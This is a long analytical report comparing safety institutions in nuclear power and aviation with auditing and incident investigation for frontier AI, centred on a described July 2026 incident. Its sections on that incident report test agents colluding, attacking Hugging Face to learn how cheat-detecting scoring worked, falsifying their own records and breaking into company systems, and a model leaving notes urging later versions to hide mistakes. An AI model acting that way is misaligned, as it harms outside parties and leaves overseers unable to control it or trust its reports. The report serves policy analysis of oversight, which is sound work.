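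The fees that nuclear plants pay show that companies can fund their auditors if someone else sets the fees and chooses the auditors. A standards body could collect a fee from every AI company and assign assessors to each, and it would do this better if it did not depend on those companies for its existence. Hatheway would prefer a network of independent institutes funded by governments and charities. That would remove the companies' influence more completely, but the institutes would still need a developer's consent to study an unreleased model unless a law required access.

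Confidentiality is a harder problem, partly because the companies' concerns are reasonable. They worry that an assessor will take their methods to a competitor, and a new training technique, unlike a reactor's operating manual, can be worth billions while it stays secret. Some information about a model's weaknesses would also help attackers. Nuclear plants handle this kind of conflict by vetting inspectors and letting them see sensitive information, but restricting what they may publish. AI companies can follow the same principle by giving assessors broad access and strictly limiting what they publish, though OpenAI has been cautious about both access and publication.

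The shortage of people affects every scheme. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. If six companies need an auditor by the end of December and insist on AI specialists, they will look in the same few organisations. Many of those specialists will have friends at the companies, and some will hope to work there. Safety professionals from other industries could enlarge the supply, but only for work they can do.

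### The case for AI specialists

Assessors from other industries lack the skills for much of the work in OpenAI's programme. To judge whether training has rewarded a model for deceiving people, an assessor has to read the rewards, sample the model's behaviour at different stages and design tests that it doesn't recognise as tests. According to UA.News, OpenAI has found that a model in training had begun leaving notes that advised its later versions to hide mistakes from users. An engineer who has spent 20 years working on turbines wouldn't know where to look for such a note.

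The methods also change quickly. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. An agent that works alone for hours needs a different kind of test. An auditor who qualified in 2023 and has learned nothing since would now miss most of the danger. METR and Redwood needed people who know how agents work to find the flaw in the monitoring system.

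The case is strongest for the assignments OpenAI has chosen and doesn't extend to everything an assessor might do. A year before the programme, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave protection against blind spots as one reason for bringing in outsiders. Assessors from the AI field probably share some of OpenAI's blind spots.

OpenAI, for example, requires dissent reports before a training run continues. An inspector could pick three runs at random and ask to see the reports. She could ask whether the writer had a week or an afternoon, whether the answers to the objections were in the file before the run resumed or were added later, and whether anyone who wrote a forceful report got the same task again. She would need very little knowledge of machine learning to ask these questions, but a good deal of experience to recognise an evasive reply.

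A former resident inspector would need help evaluating the answers. If the report described a flaw in the monitoring as harmless, only an AI specialist could tell her whether it was. Inspection experience would not guarantee that she understood a problem, either. The inspectors at Davis-Besse knew a great deal about reactors but did not grasp what the acid was doing to the lid. Apollo could still give her one of its six places without losing much technical strength, but she would be of little use if she could speak only to the people on OpenAI's list.

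## Investigating and reporting AI incidents

Embedded assessors look for problems before anyone gets hurt, but after an accident, somebody has to find out what happened and warn others who could make the same mistake. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can legally compel people to cooperate, while NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of near misses. No public body did either job for AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

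### Crashes and near misses in aviation

When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team within hours. Each investigator covers one subject, such as the engines, the weather, or how the crew had slept that week. The airline must preserve the wreckage and records, and the NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony. Engineers from the manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB directs their work and does not admit their company's lawyers. A year or more later, the NTSB publishes what it thinks caused the crash and recommends changes, which only regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make mandatory.

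The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its conclusions as evidence. Witnesses have less to fear from investigators who aren't building a case against them. An inquiry that focuses on blame can also end too soon. Suppose a first officer raises the landing gear when she meant to raise the flaps. A court can stop once it has decided whether she was careless, but an investigator would also ask why she made the mistake, and might find that the two levers feel the same in the dark and that another pilot had already mixed them up.

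The mix-up in March did no damage, so investigators had no wreckage to examine. Only the crew knew about it, and the pilot might have lost his licence for reporting it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a similar case. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

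The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots did not like reporting to the agency that could ground them. NASA, which does not license pilots, took over the following year. Its analysts remove the names from each report, look for hazards and alert the people who can fix them. The FAA can't use the reports to punish pilots, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

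### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep apart. Some agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

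Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told law enforcement. Fortune reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they expected it to check for cheating. A company that believed the early accounts would respond by securing the answers. The investigators' finding is more worrying, because the agents were trying to hide how they got their results.

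### The terms of the investigation

In late July, METR described what a full independent investigation would involve. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. On 29 July, it agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation.

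Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits that it values at about $400,000. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

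| | NTSB after a crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to investigate | The NTSB | OpenAI |
| Scope | Anything that may have contributed to the crash | Seven questions, covering events up to 13 July |
| Evidence | The NTSB can demand it, and the airline must preserve it | OpenAI supplied records on request, but gave no direct access to its systems or to the main model involved |
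| Interviews | The NTSB can compel testimony | Nine OpenAI researchers talked to the investigators in some depth |
| Publication | The NTSB decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms |

Within these terms, OpenAI gave the investigators fairly generous access. They had about 285 records of agents' reasoning and actions for their first two visits, and about 1,300 by the third. The extra time helped them correct an error, since until the third visit they had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for the name of a project phase. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

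METR depends on AI companies' goodwill for access, whereas an airline can't respond to a harsh report by refusing to have its next crash investigated. The investigators knew their report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. METR acknowledges that such concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although the investigators stand by their conclusions.

The evidence was difficult in ways that few accident investigators would recognise. The records were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. The investigators could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied. The attacking agents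 had also falsified entries in over 7 per cent of the records, a problem that air crash investigators do not face with flight recorders. The examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. It covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents broke into the company's own systems over the next six days. OpenAI published its own report, which METR had not seen beforehand and had not agreed to check.

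Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, asked what happened after Hugging Face repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI discovered it. Branch works for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, but an accident investigator might well have started with the same question. The attack began on a Saturday, and the investigator would have wanted to know who was on duty, what the monitors showed them and whether they had the authority to stop the test.

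### What the reporting laws missed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and this attack apparently injured nobody. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, which is closer to what happened, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the attack.

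OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union, where the AI Act and the code of practice cover serious incidents. However, Kara points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the industry. Like TWA in 1974, a competitor running a similar test in August would have had no right to know what had gone wrong in July.

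Researchers had warned of these gaps before the attack. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the United States had no concerted effort to monitor and compile AI incidents, and looked to other industries' reporting systems for ideas. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It defined incidents to include near misses as well as events that did harm, and noted that by July 2025 there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident.

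Kara also wants to require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and governments would specify which data developers must preserve, much as they require flight recorders in aircraft. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. Kara calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, as registration marks do for aircraft. Hugging Face seems to have fought off the intruding agents without knowing who was running them.

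GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents mainly from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers. These disclosures were useful, but Hugging Face could report this attack only because it had noticed it. If an agent broke out of a test and harmed no other company, only its developer could report the incident.

Congress could write a similar gap into federal law. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the attack as a reason. Developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow down or stop a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system offered to others. The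 attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo independent audits. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding new duties in these areas. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stronger protections, though she had not yet published the revised text.

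### A federal investigation board

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect the companies, it would investigate only after a clear trigger, look only at the incident itself and keep some information confidential.

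Politicians took up the idea quickly. Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

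Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes a board that would look for root causes and recommend improvements, but could not regulate companies or assign civil or criminal liability. The NTSB's role is limited in the same way. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

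In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was also inspired by the NTSB but could not subpoena anyone. Microsoft nevertheless cooperated with its review of a Chinese break-in to the company's email service, and in 2024 the board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. A board established by Congress would be harder to disband, and it would need the power to demand evidence from companies that do not cooperate voluntarily.

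The board's place within CISA could become a problem, because the board might have to investigate incidents that CISA should have helped prevent. The NTSB started out inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 for much the same reason. The board would also cover only major cyber incidents, so it probably couldn't investigate a case in which an AI agent secretly falsified research results within its own company.

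Both boards were still proposals in early December. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, and *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the hacks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be.

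Congress could obtain records that METR never saw. But lawmakers hold hearings in public, partly to establish who is responsible. An engineer who might tell an NTSB investigator that he had ignored an alert will probably follow his lawyer's advice and tell a committee as little as possible. Hearings are therefore a poor substitute for an investigation board, even if they are the quickest way to get the evidence.

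### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology industry group that includes the Linux Foundation, had made their own proposal in August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced their draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially share lessons from their AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the main deadlines.

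| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account of the facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on the repairs |

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence, including the agents' instructions and a record of their actions. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. It would do ASRS's work and a small part of the NTSB's, because it would analyse members' accounts of an incident but have no power to check them.

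The draft is usefully stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act in that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report an incident even if somebody had believed the environment was simulated, so a company could not leave the Hugging Face attack unreported on the grounds that it was only a test.

Reporting deadlines alone would have done little to speed up disclosure in July. OpenAI went public the day after it connected the attack to its own test, well within four business days. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone and so could not have reported it.

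SAFE's greater weakness is legal. A private exchange can promise to keep a report secret, but it can't stop a court from ordering a member to hand over its copy, or a regulator from using an admission against the company. ASRS can make its promise to pilots because the FAA has bound itself by a rule. Without similar protection, a company's lawyers will want to read the report before it goes to SAFE, and they may remove what would have helped other members most. In August, SAFE was a draft for public comment. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would also write rules for reporting incidents, so companies could end up with two schemes that both lack legal protection.

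### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the 2018 Turing Award. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want the body to set industry-wide containment standards, keep a registry of significant security incidents, and eventually make that registry public. They also want frontier models to be "air-gapped" at first, meaning physically cut off from outside networks.

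An air gap is a familiar kind of safety measure that works even if nobody has anticipated how an agent might get out. But a company can't test how well an agent does many of the jobs customers will give it without internet access, so it would eventually have to connect the agent and rely on other safeguards. The scientists acknowledge this by writing "initially", and the hard part of the standard will be specifying when a model may leave isolation.

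A public registry would disclose more than SAFE, which would keep first reports confidential. But companies will write more cautiously for the public than for each other. In aviation, NASA removes names from ASRS reports before they are published, and a registry could likewise remove details that would help attackers.

The letter is not binding, and the most obvious candidates to act on it were not enthusiastic. Days before it appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The investigation board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced a month after the letter, would be American rather than international and would not set containment standards.

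### How punishment affects disclosure

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, thinks the rules should above all encourage companies to disclose incidents quickly. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, he warns that companies may hide weaknesses if reporting them would "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a report to the Department of Homeland Security would give the department grounds to consider a shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Pilots distrusted the FAA's own reporting scheme in 1975 for a similar reason.

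The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours, which would shield developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, the paper suggested that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. Kara also recommends trying out safe harbours.

Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls. A manufacturer often discovers a defect that no customer or regulator could see, so it needs a reason to report the defect and must also expect consequences if it doesn't. Legal protection alone would provide only the reason to report. A company that could report any incident without penalty would have little reason to spend money on preventing the next one.

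Aviation limits the protection. The NTSB's conclusions can't be used in court, but a victim's family can still sue the airline, and a report to ASRS doesn't protect a pilot who crashes. An AI law could protect a report in the same way while leaving the company liable for the incident it describes. Hugging Face could then still claim compensation but would have to prove its case with other evidence.

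ASRS would be harder to copy than the NTSB. It protects individual pilots, whereas most AI proposals protect companies. But it is an engineer who knows that the monitors were off on Saturday night. After OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had helped investigate the attack, her colleagues may want stronger protection than a safe harbour for their employer. Anonymity also works less well in AI. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so an anonymous report could come from any of them. Only a few companies run tests like OpenAI's, and anyone there who read about an agent escaping during a particular test would quickly guess who wrote the report. A public agency could still receive such reports and publish only general warnings, as long as it had no power over the company and the law forbade retaliation.

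### Bad engineering or a new hazard

CNA reports that LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter, sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk from AI. The letter partly supports this view. It describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger barriers and procedures could have prevented, as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Branch calls the attack a foreseeable failure of governance, because OpenAI chose the test conditions and deliberately left some safeguards off.

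If this is right, AI companies need people who already know how to isolate a dangerous process, limit what each part can reach and make sure someone monitors it. Many would be cybersecurity engineers, but a process safety engineer from a chemical plant could also contribute. Before the test, she could have asked what an agent would do if its task proved impossible, as some tasks did. Only an AI specialist could have answered, but almost anyone could have checked whether the team had asked the question.

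Other features of the attack have no good precedent in chemical plants. According to METR, many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems covers parts that interact in unforeseen ways, but not parts that try to get around the safeguards. The agents also used a previously unknown security flaw, so following standard practice might not have contained them.

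On this view, safety professionals know less about the danger than they would in their own industries. AI specialists have to lead the technical work, because only someone who understands the agents' training could explain why they tried to escape.

Bad engineering better explains how the agents got out and why OpenAI took so long to notice. It doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined an attack they knew was out of bounds, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how training produced that behaviour. Even if LeCun is right about the cause of this incident, the agents are still a new kind of hazard, because better barriers will have to hold against more capable models next year.

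An investigation board would therefore need AI specialists to interpret the agents' records and experienced accident investigators to ask about Saturday's shift. The BRIDGE AI Act, introduced on the same day as the ROOT CAUSE Act, would recruit AI specialists to CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. None of the bills introduced that day would bring accident investigators into AI.

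## How practitioners enter AI work and what stands in their way

AI companies don't have to hire anyone from safety-critical industries, so safety professionals who want to work on AI have to find their own way in. Simon Mylius entered through a research fellowship, Heidy Khlaaf through a job at OpenAI, and Missy Cummings through a government appointment. Each gained some influence but soon found that it was limited.

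### Simon Mylius and the incident reports

Simon Mylius spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems in hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. In *Simon Mylius*, a first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute, he says that STPA, safety cases and incident investigation are mature and proven but largely absent from frontier AI. He wants to reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, and considers adapting these methods to AI one of the most valuable ways safety engineers can help.

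He entered AI work through a 2025 winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he tried STPA on frontier AI. As a fellow he also built a tool for sorting reports of AI incidents, which *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents as a proof of concept. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and experts fill mostly with news stories, lists incidents involving self-driving cars alongside those involving chatbots. His tool uses a language model to summarise each incident and classify the risk. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of harm in ten categories, from physical injury to loss of privacy. For this step the model receives only a structured list of harms, because journalists' commentary had led it to misjudge some incidents. It also gives a short reason for every classification, so that a person can trace a mistake.

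In early spot checks of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, about 20 per cent of the severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so roughly 320 would have doubtful ratings at that rate, though the team has since improved the tool. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers.

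The tracker gave Mylius access to officials, and little more than a year after his fellowship he was advising on how governments should count AI incidents. The OECD's *Simon Mylius* lists him as a member of its expert group on AI incidents. Slides in McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, from a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents held by the American standards agency NIST, list him as joint leader of a project that applies public health methods to such incidents. He was also technical lead of an observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, that searched public information for early signs of AI systems scheming against people.

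Mylius has much poorer evidence than he would have had in his old industry. An engineer who investigates a leaking hydrogen valve can examine the valve on a bench, and the manufacturer's warranty records show how many others have leaked. Mylius mostly has newspaper articles. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, so it is often impossible to tell which company to warn. A rise in reports may also mean that more journalists are writing about AI.

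Mylius and his colleagues hope that techniques from disease surveillance will help. Health agencies estimate how many people have flu from the number who see a doctor, although most people with flu stay at home. This works reasonably well because the agencies have decades of experience with who stays at home, but nobody has comparable experience with AI incidents.

### Heidy Khlaaf inside and outside OpenAI

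Khlaaf has a doctorate in computer science and has led safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation where she is chief AI scientist. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. There she led the safety evaluation of Codex, including the hazard analysis.

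Her employer says the framework she developed there is now a "de facto methodology" across AI companies. This is doubtful for the hazard analysis itself, since Mylius found no systematic hazard analysis in any company's safety framework four years later. It is more plausible for the tests of the model's abilities that came before the hazard analysis, because all the leading companies now run such tests, though they might have done so without her.

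Khlaaf later worked for the security firm Trail of Bits and joined AI Now in 2024. She has since become one of the AI companies' most persistent critics from within the safety profession. She thinks the companies are too casual about using generative AI where mistakes are dangerous, including in military work. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and later signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and Anthropic won a contract of the same size. Under Khlaaf's Codex scheme, an analyst would have to rate a hazard again for a new customer, because the same bug can be minor in a shopping website and catastrophic in a weapon.

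In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she also blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, saying that basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" it. She adds that describing models as having their own intentions lets the company avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its products are. She may be right about the company's incentives, but the agents used a previously unknown security flaw, so the public evidence doesn't show that basic practices could have prevented the attack "perfectly".

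At OpenAI, Khlaaf could question the people who had built the model and propose changes before release, but she worked on one product for less than a year. Today she can criticise any company without asking a manager, and journalists often quote her, but she depends on what the companies publish. She also objects to this dependence in AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, pointing out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about their intellectual property.

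Khlaaf and Mylius use many of the same methods but disagree about the danger that AI will kill everyone. When a journalist asked Khlaaf in September 2026 whether it would, she replied that scientific claims must be falsifiable, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. Mylius sees that danger as a reason to do the work. A company that hires a safety engineer therefore can't assume it knows which risks she will want to work on first.

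### Missy Cummings and Tesla's supporters

Cummings flew fighter jets for the US Navy before she became a human-factors engineer and studied how people supervise automated machines. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, appointed her as a senior adviser. The agency can investigate a car's software and order the manufacturer to recall the car, and no American agency has a comparable power over chatbots.

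She had already criticised Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and worried that drivers would stop watching the road once the car seemed able to drive itself. Tesla's supporters started a petition against her appointment, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly accused her of bias. Her critics also pointed out that she sat on the board of Veoneer, which made sensors for driver-assistance systems.

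The question about Veoneer was fair, and regulators can handle it in ordinary ways, such as asking an adviser to leave a board or stay out of certain cases. The accusation of bias is harder to handle, because anyone who has studied a product closely enough to advise a regulator about it has probably published an opinion. If the regulator rejected everyone who had criticised a manufacturer, it would be left with people who had praised the product or never studied it.

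Cummings left the agency after little more than a year and returned to university research. The regulator had opened its investigation of Autopilot shortly before she arrived, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after she left. It is hard to say how much her advice contributed. Her case also concerns cars, which have a defined use and an established regulator. An adviser on frontier AI could face equally hostile supporters without the backing of an agency that can order recalls.

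### A system safety engineer's complaint

In 2026 another system safety engineer asked on an online forum why the profession was absent from AI researchers' discussions of safety. The engineer has designed safety cases, attended police-led investigations of failure sites and run experiments to help courts decide who was liable. The engineer believes that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and so spends time with both safety engineers and people who share that concern, two groups that seldom talk to each other.

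According to the post, both groups are at fault. Many safety professionals underrate what is new about AI and assume their existing methods will transfer easily, and some refuse to accept that AI poses a serious risk at all. Many AI researchers rightly reject this assumption of easy transfer, but some then dismiss the whole discipline of assurance, including what its practitioners know about organisations and independent checking. The engineer had talked to some AI organisations and found them deeply sceptical that system safety applied to their work.

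In the post's best example, engineers who write requirements for a self-driving vehicle learn to ask how the vehicle might follow each one in the stupidest or most inconvenient way. A delivery robot told to minimise the time it spends near pedestrians, for instance, could comply by racing past them. AI researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. The engineer has seen this in both fields and thinks that they differ mainly in the vocabulary they use for it.

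This is one practitioner's account, and other engineers may have had a warmer welcome. The post doesn't name the sceptical organisations or say how many there were. It also overstates how little AI researchers have taken from system safety, since they had already been writing about safety cases for two years. The comparison between the two fields works better for the robot than for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, while the robot has no idea that anyone would object to its speed. By treating these as much the same problem, the engineer may be underrating what is new in AI, the same fault the engineer criticises in other safety professionals.

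The engineer considers three explanations for the profession's absence. The methods may not scale to frontier AI, safety professionals may have failed to explain them in terms that AI researchers respect, or "safety" in AI may still mean testing what models can do. These call for different remedies, since explaining the methods better won't help if they don't work, and even working methods won't help people who think they belong to another subject.

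### What counts as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine that last possibility. They mainly ask what "AI safety" should mean, rather than what it currently means. They argue that a good definition should explain what the field's typical research has in common, and that using it should help reduce the harm AI does. The definition matters in practice because it affects who gets funding, who reads whose work and whom politicians ask for advice.

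They compare three definitions. On the "Safety Conception", which they favour, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. On the "Engineering Conception", AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so research belongs to it only if it uses that discipline's methods. A few examples show how they differ:

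| Research project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard analysis of a chatbot that recommends drug doses | Included | Excluded | Included |
| A philosophical argument that advanced AI would tend to seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
| An essay on whether a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
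| A hazard analysis of a future model that could help to make a biological weapon | Included | Included | Included |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the Engineering Conception mainly because it excludes work that aims to prevent harm without using engineering methods. For example, philosophers did much of the early work on why an AI might resist its makers, and governance researchers have proposed licences for very large models. If only engineers counted as experts, governments would hear less from both groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that safety engineering has no precedent for harm caused by autonomous AI agents. They also consider a looser definition, on which AI safety resembles safety engineering only in trying to prevent harm, but they argue that this is just the Safety Conception under another name.

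Their argument is sound, but few safety professionals need to make the claim it refutes. Koessler and Schuett, for instance, recommended risk management techniques to AI companies without suggesting that every AI safety researcher should use them. The Safety Conception would benefit safety engineers, because governments would consult people according to how much they know about preventing harm.

Even if a broad definition of AI safety makes engineers from other industries eligible for grants, they may still not get them. Funding panels have to judge which projects would prevent the most harm, and a panel of machine learning researchers may go on ranking a new test for deception above a study of who answers alarms at night.

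In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Carnegie Mellon philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025) complains that politicians, journalists and technology entrepreneurs increasingly equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, a view she calls the Catastrophic Conception. She blames this view for keeping engineers out and for sidelining the safety and system engineers who are already repairing today's unreliable systems. She adds that it may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and put off practical lawmakers who think it sounds like science fiction.

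Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023 to find out what researchers in the field study. Only a very small fraction explicitly concerned extinction. About two thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk, and many dealt with ordinary engineering problems or cybersecurity. She concludes that AI is the latest in a line of dangerous technologies and that its governance should borrow from the institutions that regulate aircraft and medicines.

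The review supports her claim that the public debate misrepresents the research. It is weaker evidence that the debate has pushed engineers aside, because counting papers doesn't show who failed to get a job or a grant. Her sample also ends before AI researchers took up safety cases, and it leaves out much of the work that frontier AI companies rely on, which often appears online without peer review. Counting what those companies' own safety staff work on might give quite different results.

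Kasirzadeh's opponents argue that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She replies that aircraft inspection also began modestly and improved over decades of failures. This is the weak point of her case, because the people who worry about extinction don't expect to have decades or a second attempt. Her opponents also argue that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to a serious problem. She replies, more convincingly, that companies and regulators that have shown they can prevent small accidents will find it easier to get public support for expensive precautions against large ones.

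### Whether safety engineers should widen their own scope

Safety engineers define safety more narrowly. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the most common definition in industry, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic controls in factories and cars use much the same definition. Railway signal designers can usually agree on whether an event counts as a safety problem, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

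AI researchers and the public now use the word "safety" much more broadly. Fearnley and Habli compare this to what psychologists call *concept creep*, the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children against someone weaker, but it now also covers adults who ignore a colleague at work. "Safety" has likewise expanded to include milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, among which Fearnley and Habli count both systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence. To a railway engineer, then, the people who worry about extinction and the people who worry about biased software are both using the word in a new way.

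Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, and they attribute it partly to the technology. A chatbot can keep a lonely teenager talking late into the night, a risk that engineers of reactor control systems never had to consider.

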